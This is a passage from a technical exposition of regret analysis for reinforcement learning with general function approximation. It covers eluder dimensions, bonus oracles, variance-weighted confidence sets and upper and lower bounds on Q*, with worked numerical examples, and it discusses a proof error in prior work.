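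Neural networks have the same problem. A ReLU neuron with threshold b outputs max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − b). If the inputs lie on a sphere and the threshold is high, the output is zero except in a small cap around the direction of w, and a high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many disjoint caps. Foster and Rakhlin note that the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, although a different algorithm can learn this class with less data.

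Li proves that a version of the eluder dimension for policy classes is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. The star number is the largest number of points for which the class contains a base function and, for each point, another function that differs from the base at that point and none of the others. The million-cell class has a large star number. The threshold dimension is the largest number of points that can be ordered so that, for each position, the class contains a function that switches value there. Li also finds classes with a small eluder dimension that no low-dimensional linear model can represent, so guarantees based on the eluder dimension extend well beyond linear and generalised linear functions.

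### The generalised eluder dimension

The original definition has no place for weights. Agarwal and colleagues replace the longest sequence with a sum of squared widths,

dim(F) = sup Σ min(1, D²(zᵢ)/σ̄ᵢ²),

where D(zᵢ) is the width given the data before zᵢ. The supremum runs over all sequences of K pairs and all choices of σ̄ᵢ ≥ α, for some floor α > 0. Dividing by σ̄ᵢ² compares the uncertainty at zᵢ with the noise in the observation about to be made there. A precise observation at an uncertain pair counts the most, but the cap ensures that no observation counts for more than 1.

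For linear functions this sum is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof follows the determinant of Λ as data arrive. Write xᵢ = φ(zᵢ)/σ̄ᵢ and let Λᵢ be the matrix before observation i. The term for observation i is then min(1, qᵢ) with qᵢ = xᵢᵀΛᵢ⁻¹xᵢ. The observation adds xᵢxᵢᵀ to the matrix, and a standard identity gives

det Λᵢ₊₁ = (1 + qᵢ)·det Λᵢ.

Since min(1, q) ≤ 2 log(1 + q) for every q ≥ 0, the sum of the terms is at most twice the logarithm of the factor by which the determinant grows:

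Σ min(1, qᵢ) ≤ 2 log(det Λ_{K+1} / det Λ₁).

The determinant starts at (λ/4B²)^d. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, it never exceeds the d-th power of the average eigenvalue. If the features have norm at most 1, each observation adds at most 1/α² to the sum of the eigenvalues, so the final average is at most λ/4B² + K/(dα²). Putting these together gives

dim(F) ≤ 2d·log(1 + 4B²K/(α²dλ)).

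Each observation with qᵢ ≥ 1 at least doubles the determinant, which can double only a limited number of times. With d = 10, B = 1/2, λ = 1 and K = 100,000, the bound is 184 if α = 1. Agarwal and colleagues set α² = 1/(KH). For H = 10, this is one millionth, and the bound rises to 461, which is still small compared with the 100,000 observations.

### Comparing the two dimensions

Agarwal and colleagues slightly overstate how close their dimension is to the original one. They state that when all weights equal 1, theirs exceeds the original, taken at scale √(λ/K), by at most 1. But a single table cell has original dimension 1, and with λ = 1 its first four visits contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 to their dimension, which is more than the 2 their bound allows.

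The two agree up to logarithmic factors. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* uses the same argument for a closely related sum. The argument groups the observations by the size of the difference f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ) that determines the width, so these differences are nearly equal within a group. If zᵢ depends on k separate batches of earlier pairs from its group, two functions that differ at zᵢ must also differ on each batch, and the squared width is at most of order 1/k. The original dimension limits how many mutually independent pairs each batch can hold. The sum within a group is therefore at most of order the original dimension times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the number of groups is logarithmic.

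The direct comparison fails when the weights vary. Suppose the agent observes one cell repeatedly, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If λ = 1, the past weights plus λ equal the weight of the next observation, so every observation adds the maximum of 1 to the sum. If α² is one in a million, this can happen 20 times, whereas 20 visits of equal weight 1 add up to only 3.6. The original dimension remains 1 because it doesn't depend on how precise the observations are. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the two dimensions incomparable.

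Up to logarithmic factors, the original dimension still bounds the generalised one, but at a scale finer by a factor of about α. This is because the observations can be sorted into groups whose weights agree to within a factor of two. The weights hardly matter inside a group, and only logarithmically many groups contribute appreciably. The finer scale can make the bound much larger for a class whose original dimension grows quickly as ε shrinks.

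### Why the exact maximum makes a poor bonus

The natural bonus at z is the largest difference |f(z) − f̂(z)| over the confidence set, or the range of values the set allows there. No smaller bonus would cover every function in the set. But this bonus can take a very large number of forms, which increases N_b, and the squared radius of the set grows with log N_b.

The maximum over the set generally does not belong to F, even though every f in the set does, because different functions can attain it at different z. A class of N functions has up to 2^N subsets, and each subset could have its own maximum. For N = 1,000, log N is 7, but log N_b could be as large as 693. With that value, the squared radius in the worked case would rise from 23 to about 1,400, and reaching an accuracy of 0.1 would take 140,000 visits instead of 2,300.

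Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that the agent has access to a bonus oracle. This is a procedure that takes the data, the weights, the fit and the radius, and returns a function b that meets three requirements:

1. **Limited complexity.** The function b is non-negative and belongs to a fixed class of N_b functions.
2. **Validity.** At every z, b(z) is at least the largest |f(z) − f̂(z)| over the confidence set.
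3. **Tightness.** At every z, b(z) is at most C·(D(z)·√(β² + λ) + ε_b·β), where C is a constant and ε_b is a small error allowance.

Validity makes the fit plus the bonus an upper bound on the regression target. Tightness bounds the bonus in terms of D, so the generalised eluder dimension limits the total bonus along the agent's path. A bonus of 1 everywhere would be simple and, for values in [0,1], valid, but it would not be tight because it would never shrink.

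Their algorithm also needs the oracle to be consistent, meaning that the bonus at a given pair never rises as data accumulate. Zhao and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, which requires a computable quantity between D and C·D and allows the bonus class to be infinite as long as its covering number is finite.

### The elliptical bonus

For linear functions, the width already has a simple formula, and the bonus is

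b(z) = √(β² + λ)·√(φ(z)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(z)).

It is valid by the error bound at the start of this section, and tight with C = 1 for the full linear class because the elliptical norm equals D. Agarwal and colleagues run their regressions over a finite cover of the linear class, which makes C slightly larger and adds a small ε_b.

Each bonus has the form b(z) = √(φ(z)ᵀAφ(z)) with A = (β² + λ)Λ⁻¹. When features have norm at most 1, replacing A with a matrix at distance at most ε² changes φᵀAφ by at most ε², and so changes the bonus by at most ε. To count the possible bonuses at precision ε, we therefore only need to cover the set of possible matrices at precision ε². A symmetric matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, so log N_b is of order d², up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 100 there are 5,050 entries, compared with 100 weights for a function in the class.

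Consistency is immediate when β is constant, because new data can only increase Λ and so can only reduce the norm. The computation is also easy. The agent needs the feature map and the inverse of a d-by-d matrix, which it can update after each observation in about d² operations.

### Sensitivity sub-sampling

A general class has no matrix that summarises the data, so F-LSVI relies on its sub-sample of influential points. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* measures a point's influence by its sensitivity, the largest share of the total squared difference between two functions that the point can account for. Suppose the agent has visited one cell of a table 9,999 times and another cell once. Each of the 9,999 visits has sensitivity 1/9,999, because the others give the same information, but the single visit has sensitivity 1. A uniform sample of one per cent of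 the data would probably miss that visit and so lose all evidence about the second cell.

The sensitivities in this example add up to 2. In general, their sum is at most the original eluder dimension times two logarithmic factors, so only a limited number of data points can be important.

F-LSVI draws its sub-sample afresh from the whole dataset in every episode. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, by Kong and colleagues, builds one up as data arrive, and Agarwal and colleagues add weights to it. When the agent visits a new pair z, the procedure is as follows:

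1. Compute a score for z. This is essentially D²(z)/σ̄²(z), capped at 1, with the sub-sample in place of the full data and β² in place of λ.
2. Multiply the score by a constant times log(KN/δ) and cap the result at 1. Round it up to a probability p for which 1/p is a whole number.
3. With probability p, add 1/p copies of z to the sub-sample, with its weight. Otherwise leave the sub-sample unchanged.
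4. Take as the bonus at any pair the largest difference there between two functions whose weighted squared difference on the sub-sample is at most 100β².

A pair with p = 0.01, for instance, is kept with probability 0.01 and, if kept, is added to the sub-sample as 100 copies. It therefore counts once on average, so the expected squared difference between any two fixed functions is the same on the sub-sample as on the full data set. A pair that could contribute a large share of the total has a high score and so a high probability of being kept, which keeps the variance low. A concentration inequality then shows that the sub-sample approximately preserves the squared difference between any two fixed functions. The factor log(KN/δ) in the sampling probability allows a union bound over all pairs of functions.

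The resulting bonus is at least the range of the original confidence set and at most the largest difference that the full data would allow with a radius 100 times as large. It therefore satisfies the tightness requirement with C = 100 and ε_b = 0. This constant does not change the order of the regret bound, but it matters in practice. With a squared radius of 23, the guarantee ensures that the bonus at a state-action pair is below 1 only after the agent has visited the pair 240,000 times. Even if the sub-sample reproduced the full data perfectly, this would take 2,300 visits.

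The number of distinct pairs in the sub-sample is at most of order dim(F)·log(KN/δ), where dim(F) is the generalised eluder dimension. Specifying each pair takes about log|S×A|, where |S×A| is the number of state-action pairs. Hence

log N_b is of order dim(F)·log(KN/δ)·log(K|S×A|/δ).

For an infinite state space, the method first rounds each state-action pair to a point in a finite cover, whose size replaces |S×A|. The online version is consistent if β is constant, because it only adds points and each added point tightens the constraint in the last step. A freshly drawn sub-sample could omit an important point that an earlier one contained, which would raise the bonus.

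For a linear class, this count gives log N_b of order d²·log|S×A|, which is worse than the elliptical bonus gives. The sensitivity in the linear case equals the leverage score, a standard measure of a data point's influence in linear regression, so inequalities for random matrices can reduce the number of distinct points from order d² to order d. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* notes that these inequalities are not available for general classes.

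Both the score and the bonus involve a maximum over pairs of functions, which may be hard to compute. Kong and colleagues reduce each to a small number of weighted least-squares problems on the sub-sample, and assume an oracle that solves them exactly. For classes such as neural networks, they suggest gradient methods, which often find a good fit but do not guarantee the best one. If the maximisation stops short, the bonus is too small to be valid. The radius is also hard to compute, since its formula in F-LSVI contains the eluder dimension, which is rarely known for a network. The F-LSVI paper proposes treating the radius as a tuning parameter in that case, which gives up the guarantee that the set contains its target.

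## Weighting the data by variance

Suppose an agent estimates a mean from 200 samples. Half have variance 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, and the other half have variance 0.0025. The plain average has standard error √(100 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.0025)/200, or about 0.025. The 100 precise samples alone would give 0.005, so including the noisy half makes the standard error about five times larger. If the agent instead weights each sample by the inverse of its variance, the total weight is 100/0.25 + 100/0.0025 = 40,400, and the standard error is 1/√40,400, just under 0.005.

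The same holds for regression. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, point out that when the inputs are fixed in advance, least squares with inverse-variance weights has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator.

In reinforcement learning, the noise varies across state-action pairs. In the two-step example, the label for going left has no noise because that action always leads to B, while the label for going right has variance 0.047. Over long episodes, most steps must have little noise. The variance of an episode's total reward equals the expected sum of the variances of rₕ + V^π(s′) at the individual steps, where π is the policy in use. A total between 0 and 1 has variance at most 0.25, so the average over steps is at most 1/(4H), or 0.0025 for H = 100. The radius of an unweighted confidence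 set doesn't reflect this, because it allows for the worst noise at every data point.

### Freedman's inequality

To benefit from low variance, the confidence set needs a concentration inequality that depends on it. Freedman's inequality does this for martingales. Let x₁, …, xₙ be random terms that each have mean zero given the past. If every |xᵢ| is at most M and the conditional variances sum to at most V², then with probability at least 1 − δ

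Σ xᵢ ≤ 2V√(log(1/δ)) + M·log(1/δ).

For a thousand draws from [0,1] with variance 0.0025 and δ = 0.05, applying this in both directions puts the average within 0.0098 of its mean, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.043. More than a third of the 0.0098 comes from the term with M, which is needed because a variable with a tiny variance can still occasionally take a value far from its mean. Most of the difficulties below come from this term.

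### From tables to linear models

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) compares two bonuses for a state-action pair with n visits in the tabular setting. The first is proportional to the largest possible value divided by √n. The second replaces the largest value with the standard deviation of the estimated value at the next state, and adds smaller terms to correct for errors in that estimate. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1, the second bonus improves the leading term of the regret from order √(HSAK) to order √(SAK).

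Azar and colleagues also applied the concentration inequality to a single number, the average of V* over next states, rather than to the S transition probabilities of each state-action pair, as earlier methods did. The agent does not know V* and averages its own estimate instead, so they treated the difference between the two separately. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this difference is harder to handle because the estimate, unlike V*, depends on the data. The monograph's bound for the data-dependent part has an extra factor of S.

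This part contributes a term of order HS²A to the regret bound, and that term grows with K only through logarithmic factors. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) reduces the term's constant from 2,500 to 616, though both constants must be multiplied by a factor of e that the original proof omits. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.01, the refined bound exceeds K, and so is uninformative, until K passes five billion.

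Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári applied variance-weighted value-targeted regression to linear mixture MDPs, in which the transition model is a combination of d known models with unknown coefficients. They identified two reasons why the unweighted version is too conservative: its confidence radius is proportional to the largest value instead of the standard deviation, and it treats all observations as equally noisy. They proved a vector version of Bernstein's inequality that reduces the radius from order R√d to order σ√d + R when the noise has size at most R and variance at most σ². They then divided each observation by σ̄ᵢ, an upper bound on its standard deviation, so that the rescaled noise has variance at most 1. Lattimore and colleagues in 2015 and Kirschner and Krause in 2018 had used similar weighted estimators for bandits with more restricted noise.

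Dividing by σ̄ᵢ also raises the largest possible noise from R to R/σ̄ᵢ, so the weights need a limit. If σ̄ᵢ is never below R/√d, the radius stays at order √d. But the regret of the bandit version then includes a term of order R√(dK), even when the variance is zero. That is much more regret than should be necessary, because about d noiseless observations are enough to determine d coefficients.

*Improved Variance-Aware Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Linear Mixture MDP* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with unweighted sets using a one-dimensional example in which every feature equals 1/√K and the variance σ² is tiny. The radius contains a constant for the size of the noise, so the error bounds sum to at least order √K over K rounds. The paper's own method achieves order √(Kσ² + 1). Instead of using least squares, it eliminates coefficient vectors that fail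 variance-sensitive tests in any of many directions. It doesn't require the variances to be known, but the paper gives no efficient way to run it, and its bandit regret is of order d^4.5·√(Σσᵢ²) + d⁵, where d^4.5 is about 32,000 for d = 10.

Zhou and Gu (2022), in *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, returned to least squares and solved the problem by changing the weights. They set

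σ̄ᵢ = max{ σᵢ, α, γ·√D(zᵢ) },

where α and γ are constants and D(zᵢ) is the elliptical norm of the new feature vector, which is the width for linear functions. An observation in an unfamiliar direction therefore gets a low weight even if its variance is small. With known variances, the bandit regret falls to order d√(Σσᵢ²) + d. For linear mixture MDPs with total reward at most 1 and the same transitions at every step, Zhou and Gu obtain order d√K + d², and the leading term matches their lower bound.

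These results rely on each transition keeping its original label. Fitted value iteration recomputes every label in every episode, so a weight chosen in episode 10 must still be valid for the labels of episode 10,000. Hu, Chen and Huang extended variance weighting to linear MDPs in 2022, but Agarwal and colleagues found an error in how the proof handles these changing labels. The proof requires the upper bounds from early episodes to stay above the optimistic values of all later episodes, and the induction meant to show this fails.

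### Weighted regression for a general class

Fix a step h and an episode k. For each earlier episode i, the agent has a pair zᵢ, a reward rᵢ and a next state s′ᵢ. Let V̂ be its current optimistic value function for step h+1, with values in [0,1]. The weighted fit is the function f̂ in Fₕ that minimises

Σ (f(zᵢ) − rᵢ − V̂(s′ᵢ))²/σ̄ᵢ²,

and the weighted confidence set of radius β around f̂ should contain the backup m = TₕV̂, which lies in Fₕ by completeness.

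The agent sets σ̄ᵢ in episode i, after choosing its action but before seeing the reward and next state, and never changes it. If the weight depended on that outcome, the weighted noise might no longer have mean zero.

The proof requires two conditions for every past data point:

- σᵢ² is at least the variance of r + V*(s′) given zᵢ.
- The expected value of |V̂(s′) − V*(s′)| given zᵢ is at most Gᵢ, a gap that the agent could already compute in episode i.

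Agarwal and colleagues satisfy both the variance condition and the gap condition by using separate upper and lower bounds on Q*, and Gᵢ is the difference between these bounds at zᵢ. The variance condition involves V* because V* never changes, while a bound on the variance of the current V̂ might not hold for the next one. The gap condition involves V̂, so Gᵢ has to remain valid for the optimistic value functions of all later episodes.

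Let B = log(N³N_b/δ). With simplified constants, the weights come from

σ̄ᵢ² = max{ σᵢ², α², B·Gᵢ, 4B·D(zᵢ) },

where D(zᵢ) is the weighted width given the data before zᵢ. The constants in VOQL, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, are larger.

### Splitting the noise

The noise in a label is rᵢ + V̂(s′ᵢ) − m(zᵢ). Adding and subtracting V*(s′ᵢ) splits it into ηᵢ + ζᵢ, where

ηᵢ = rᵢ + V*(s′ᵢ) − E[r + V*(s′) | zᵢ],

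ζᵢ = V̂(s′ᵢ) − V*(s′ᵢ) − E[V̂(s′) − V*(s′) | zᵢ].

In the two-step example, suppose the agent values C at 0.9 instead of 0.8. The label for going right is then 0.9 or 0.3, with mean 0.75, so the noise is +0.15 or −0.45. This noise is the sum of η, which is +0.125 or −0.375, and ζ, which is +0.025 or −0.075. The variance of η is 0.047, and that of ζ is 0.0019 and falls to zero as the agent's value for C approaches 0.8.

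Only ζ depends on V̂, so the bonuses affect the noise only through ζ, which becomes small as the agent learns. Agarwal and colleagues describe this split as a model-free counterpart of the one Azar and colleagues used in the tabular setting.

### Proof of the radius

Write Δᵢ for f̂(zᵢ) − m(zᵢ) and S for the sum of Δᵢ²/σ̄ᵢ², which is the quantity to bound. Since f̂ minimises the weighted loss and m is in the class, the argument for the unweighted set gives

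S ≤ 2 Σ Δᵢηᵢ/σ̄ᵢ² + 2 Σ Δᵢζᵢ/σ̄ᵢ².

Freedman's inequality applies to each sum separately, and needs a bound on the largest term and on the total variance. The bound on the largest term is the same for both. Neither ηᵢ nor ζᵢ exceeds 2 in absolute value, so no term exceeds 4|Δᵢ|/σ̄ᵢ². By the definition of the width, |Δᵢ| ≤ D(zᵢ)·√(λ + S). Since σ̄ᵢ² is at least 4B·D(zᵢ), every term is at most

M = √(λ + S)/B.

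**The sum with η.** By the variance condition, the variance of ηᵢ is at most σ̄ᵢ², so the term 2Δᵢηᵢ/σ̄ᵢ² has conditional variance at most 4Δᵢ²/σ̄ᵢ². These add up to at most 4S. The union bound runs over the possible pairs (f̂, m). Although V̂ can take N·N_b forms, its backup m is always one of the N functions in Fₕ, by completeness. There are therefore only N² pairs, and with A = log(N²/δ) Freedman's inequality gives

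2 Σ Δᵢηᵢ/σ̄ᵢ² ≤ 4√(A·S) + (A/B)·√(λ + S) ≤ 4√(A·S) + √(λ + S).

**The sum with ζ.** Here the noise itself depends on V̂, so the union bound has to cover N² pairs and N·N_b value functions, which is N³N_b combinations with logarithm B. The variance is much smaller, however. Because V̂ and V* both lie in [0,1], squaring their difference cannot increase its absolute value. The variance of ζᵢ is therefore at most the expected value of |V̂(s′) − V*(s′)|, which is at most Gᵢ, and hence at most σ̄ᵢ²/B. The conditional variances of the terms add up to at most 4S/B, and

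2 Σ Δᵢζᵢ/σ̄ᵢ² ≤ 2·√(4S/B)·√B + B·√(λ + S)/B = 4√S + √(λ + S).

The factor B cancels because the union bound over bonuses multiplies the variance part of the margin by √B, while the gap term in the weights divides the standard deviation by √B.

Adding the two bounds with λ = 1, and using √(1 + S) ≤ 1 + √S, gives

S ≤ (4√A + 6)·√S + 2.

This is impossible if √S exceeds 4√A + 7, so the set contains m with probability at least 1 − 2δ when

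β = 4√(log(N²/δ)) + 7.

The radius is of order √(log N) and does not depend on N_b. Applying Freedman's inequality once to all the noise, without splitting it, would require a union bound over the value functions for the whole noise term, and the radius would be of order √(log(N·N_b)). In a linear MDP with d = 100, log N is of order 100 and log N_b is of order 5,000, so splitting the noise makes the squared radius about fifty times smaller, ignoring constants.

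This derivation omits two details. First, the guarantee should hold at every step of every episode, which requires dividing δ by about KH. Second, Freedman's inequality as stated requires V and M to be fixed in advance, but here they depend on S, which is random. Agarwal and colleagues use a version that holds for the realised values, which requires a union bound over a grid of possible sizes. With K = 100,000, H = 10 and α² = 1/(KH), the grid adds about 7 to the logarithm. In their final formula, with λ = 1 and exact completeness, the squared radius is 162 times the enlarged logarithm.

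Such constants can outweigh the benefit of weighting. With 1,000 functions and δ = 0.01, the simplified formula gives β² = 584. If the agent has visited one pair n times with weight 1/σ̄², the squared error there is at most 584σ̄²/n. The unweighted set with a million possible bonuses had a squared radius of 64, so its bound is 64/n. The weighted set is tighter only when σ̄² is below about 0.11. With many more possible bonuses, the weighted set would be tighter at any variance.

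### Why the weights need four terms

The variance estimate σᵢ² controls the sum that contains η. If the true variance were 0.25 and the agent used σ̄ᵢ² = 0.0025 throughout, the total variance in Freedman's inequality could be 400S instead of 4S, and the confidence radius would no longer be valid. Overestimating the variance keeps the radius valid but uses the data less efficiently, because it gives precise observations too little weight.

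**The constant floor α²** limits the range of sizes that the grid has to cover. Without it, the weights, V and M could be arbitrarily large, and no finite grid would suffice. The floor also keeps the generalised eluder dimension finite. The grid size and this dimension depend on α only through logarithms, so the floor can be very low. With α² = 1/(KH), it adds at most 1 to the sum of all σ̄ᵢ² over K episodes of H steps. A low floor is a drawback when completeness holds only approximately, because a small error in the backup can then be weighted by up to KH in the squared radius.

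*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses a much higher floor, α² = H on a scale where values can reach H. When the total reward is at most 1, this corresponds to 1/H, about the largest average variance an episode allows. The floor therefore does not change the order of a worst-case bound, but it prevents the weights from reflecting much lower variances.

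The gap term B·Gᵢ makes the variance of ζᵢ small relative to σ̄ᵢ². If the variance were only known to be at most σ̄ᵢ², the bound on the sum of the ζᵢ would contain 4√(B·S) instead of 4√S, and the radius would return to order √B. The term also gives early data little weight. With 1,000 functions, a million bonuses and δ = 0.01, B is 39. A gap of 0.1 then makes σ̄ᵢ² at least 3.9, about 16 times 0.25, the largest variance possible for a quantity in [0,1]. The gap must fall below 0.0064 before a variance estimate of 0.25 can determine the weight.

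The width term 4B·D(zᵢ) limits M, the largest single term. Suppose a pair's label is 1 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise. The variance is about 0.0001, so inverse-variance weighting would give each observation a weight of about 10,000. If the agent happened to get a 1 on its first visit, that observation would count as much as 2,500 observations with variance 0.25. At a new pair with width 1, the width term makes σ̄ᵢ² at least 156, so the weight is below 0.01. The weight rises as data accumulate and the width falls.

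*Variance-aware robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation under heavy-tailed rewards* (Li and Sun, 2023) deals with rewards that have finite variance but no finite bound M. It uses weights of the same kind, with a variance, a constant and two width terms in the maximum. It also replaces the squared loss with a pseudo-Huber loss, which is roughly quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an extreme reward has limited influence on the fit. When the variances are known, the bandit regret is still of order d√(Σσᵢ²) + d, the same order as for bounded rewards.

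The width term adds little in the long run. For observations where it determines the weight, σ̄ᵢ² = 4B·D(zᵢ), so D(zᵢ) = 4B·D²(zᵢ)/σ̄ᵢ². Summing over those observations gives a total width of at most 4B·dim(F), where dim(F) is the generalised eluder dimension. This total grows only logarithmically with K.

Reaching the long run can take many visits, however. In a table cell with variance 0.25 and B = 39, the width term determines the weight for about the first 196,000 visits, even if the gap is zero. With variance 0.0025, it does so for about 20 million visits. During this period, the width is roughly 8B/n after n visits, which shrinks faster than the usual 1/√n but starts from a much higher level. In the low-variance cell, the weighted error bound drops below the unweighted one only after roughly 900,000 visits. These figures use the simplified constants, and the published constants would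 make them larger.

This adds a large lower-order term to the regret, which recent work has reduced. For linear MDPs, *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) lowers the term by a factor of d²H⁴ compared with LSVI-UCB++, a 2023 algorithm by He and colleagues. The term is still of order d⁵H⁴ when values can reach H.

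## Upper and lower bounds on Q* and the variance estimate they provide

The small radius of the weighted confidence set depends on the variance condition and the gap condition. Both involve V*, which the agent does not know, so the agent uses an upper and a lower bound on Q* to satisfy them.

### Two backward inductions

Let Uₕ be the upper bound at step h and Lₕ the lower bound. Both are functions of a state-action pair, and Uₕ(s) and Lₕ(s) stand for their maxima over actions. After the last step both are zero. At step h the agent fits a function û to the labels rₕ + Uₕ₊₁(s′) and, in a separate regression, a function l̂ to the labels rₕ + Lₕ₊₁(s′). With bonuses b and b′ for the two regressions, it then sets

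Uₕ = min{û + b, 1} and Lₕ = max{l̂ − b′, 0}.

The proof that U lies above Q* works backwards from the last step. Suppose that Uₕ₊₁ is at least Vₕ₊₁* in every state, and that the confidence set around û contains its target TₕUₕ₊₁. Then, at every state-action pair,

û + b ≥ TₕUₕ₊₁ ≥ TₕVₕ₊₁* = Qₕ*.

The first inequality holds because the bonus is valid, the second because backups preserve order, and the equality is the Bellman equation. Capping the sum at 1 preserves the bound because Qₕ* never exceeds 1. Taking the maximum over actions gives Uₕ(s) ≥ Vₕ*(s), which is used at step h−1. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that Lₕ ≤ Qₕ*.

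In the two-step example, C is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.3. Suppose the agent's upper and lower bounds are 0.9 and 0.7 for C, and 0.4 and 0.2 for B. The backups for going right are then 0.775 and 0.575. If the fits are 0.76 and 0.59 and both bonuses are 0.05, the upper bound is 0.81 and the lower bound is 0.54, with the true value of 0.675 in between. The lower bound needs its own regression because the optimistic fit estimates 0.775 rather than 0.675. Subtracting the bonus from that fit would give 0.71, which is above the true value.

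### What the lower bound is for

An agent that learns online acts on U so that it explores. If it acted on L, it would avoid rarely tried actions, since their lower bounds are close to zero. That caution is useful when the agent cannot collect more data.

In the online algorithms, L serves as a measuring device. The agent cannot compute how far U lies above V*, but it can compute U − L, which is at least as large. This substitute is useful only if it shrinks as the agent learns. Since û + b exceeds its target by at most 2b, and l̂ − b′ falls short of its target by at most 2b′,

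Uₕ(z) − Lₕ(z) ≤ E[Uₕ₊₁(s′) − Lₕ₊₁(s′) | z] + 2b(z) + 2b′(z).

Suppose the agent acts greedily on U and takes action a′ in state s′. Then Uₕ₊₁(s′) equals Uₕ₊₁(s′,a′), while Lₕ₊₁(s′) is at least Lₕ₊₁(s′,a′). The gap at the next state is therefore at most the gap at the next pair the agent visits, where the same inequality applies. Repeating this argument to the last step shows that the gap at a visited pair is at most the expected sum of 2b + 2b′ over the rest of the episode. The gap can stay close to 1 at pairs the agent avoids, but the agent collects no data there, so the regression needs no weights for them.

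### Estimating the variance

The variance of r + V*(s′) at a pair z is the expected square minus the square of the mean:

E[(r + V*(s′))² | z] − (E[r + V*(s′) | z])².

The agent can overestimate this by making the expected square too large and the mean too small. It fits a function ĝ to the squared labels (r + U(s′))², whose expectation is at least that of (r + V*(s′))² because U lies above V*. For the mean it uses l̂, the fit behind the lower bound. Agarwal and colleagues then add an allowance for the errors of the two regressions. With exact completeness and functions bounded by 1, their estimate is

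σ² = ĝ(z) − l̂(z)² + D₁(z)·(√(β_g² + λ) + 2√(β_l² + λ)),

where D₁ is the width with all weights equal to 1, and β_g and β_l are the radii of the confidence sets around ĝ and l̂. The factor 2 comes from writing the difference of two squares as a sum times a difference, in which the sum is at most 2. They also cap the estimate at 4.

With the bounds from the example and exact regressions, the expected square of the upper bound for going right is 3/4 × 0.81 + 1/4 × 0.16 = 0.6475, and the mean of the lower bound is 0.575. The variance estimate is therefore 0.6475 − 0.575² = 0.317, although the true variance is 0.047. The estimate falls to 0.074 once the bounds for B and C are within 0.01 of the true values. Its excess over the true variance shrinks in proportion to the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

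The allowance for regression error shrinks more slowly. The unweighted set with a million possible bonuses had a radius of 8. If both regressions have this radius, the allowance after n visits to a pair can be about 24/√n. It then takes about 92 million visits to bring the allowance down to 0.0025, the average variance per step in an episode of 100 steps. The agent may therefore need a great deal of data before it can recognise that a typical pair has little noise.

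Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, MQL-UCB ("Monotonic Q-Learning with Upper Confidence Bound"), estimates both moments from the optimistic labels. In the example, the estimated variance is 0.6475 − 0.775² ≈ 0.047, which equals the true variance because U exceeds V* by the same amount in B and C. But if U were 0.8 in both states, the estimated variance would be zero. They therefore add a term that grows with the distance between the upper and lower fits, and another to allow for regression error.

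In their main text, the regression on squared labels is unweighted, but the allowance for its error uses the weighted width. In the earlier table cell with 99 precise visits, the weighted width is about 0.01 and the unweighted width is 0.1. The allowance can therefore be too small for an unweighted fit. VOQL avoids this problem by using the unweighted width here.

All of this requires the expected squared label to lie in the function class. Agarwal and colleagues state that linear MDPs satisfy this requirement, but their definition only makes the expected reward linear in the features. If the reward is deterministic and equal to ⟨φ(z), θ⟩, and V is zero, the expected square is ⟨φ(z), θ⟩², which is generally not linear in the features. When rewards are deterministic, the agent can avoid this problem by regressing V(s′)² alone, because the rewards add nothing to the variance and the expectation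 of V(s′)² is linear in the features for every V. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2022) estimates the variance this way for known rewards.

### Why an old weight may become invalid

The agent never changes the weight it gave a data point in episode i, but in every later episode it recomputes U and therefore the labels.

This does not affect the variance condition, which concerns only V*, but it makes the gap condition harder to maintain. For every later episode k, Gᵢ must be at least the expected value of Uₖ(s′) − V*(s′) given zᵢ, where Uₖ is the upper bound in episode k. Upper bounds can rise even as data accumulate.

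In a state with V* = 0.8, the optimistic fit in episode 10 might be 0.76 with a bonus of 0.05, which gives an upper bound of 0.81. In episode 20 the fit might be 0.83 with a bonus of 0.04, which gives an upper bound of 0.87. Both bounds are valid, but the upper bound has risen by 0.06 because the fit rose by more than the bonus shrank. If the separate regression for the lower bound gave 0.84 in episode 10, also with a bonus of 0.05, the lower bound was 0.79 and the gap between the bounds was only 0.02. Ten episodes later, the upper bound is 0.07 above V*. A weight based on the gap of 0.02 would therefore give the data point too much influence, and the proof of the small radius would fail.

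### The error in the over-optimistic induction

Hu and colleagues tried to prevent this with an "over-optimistic" function U⁺, which contains an extra bonus. They intended U⁺ᵢ, the function from episode i, to lie above Uₖ for every later episode k, so that a gap the agent computed in episode i would remain large enough.

Agarwal and colleagues locate the error in the backward induction for this ordering. The induction assumes that U⁺ᵢ ≥ Uₖ at step h+1 and has to show the same at step h. The published proof reduces the difference between the two functions at step h to

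TₕUᵢ − TₕUₖ,

where Uᵢ and Uₖ are the functions for step h+1, and concludes from the assumption that this is not negative. But the assumption compares Uₖ with the over-optimistic function U⁺ᵢ, while the difference contains the ordinary upper bound Uᵢ.

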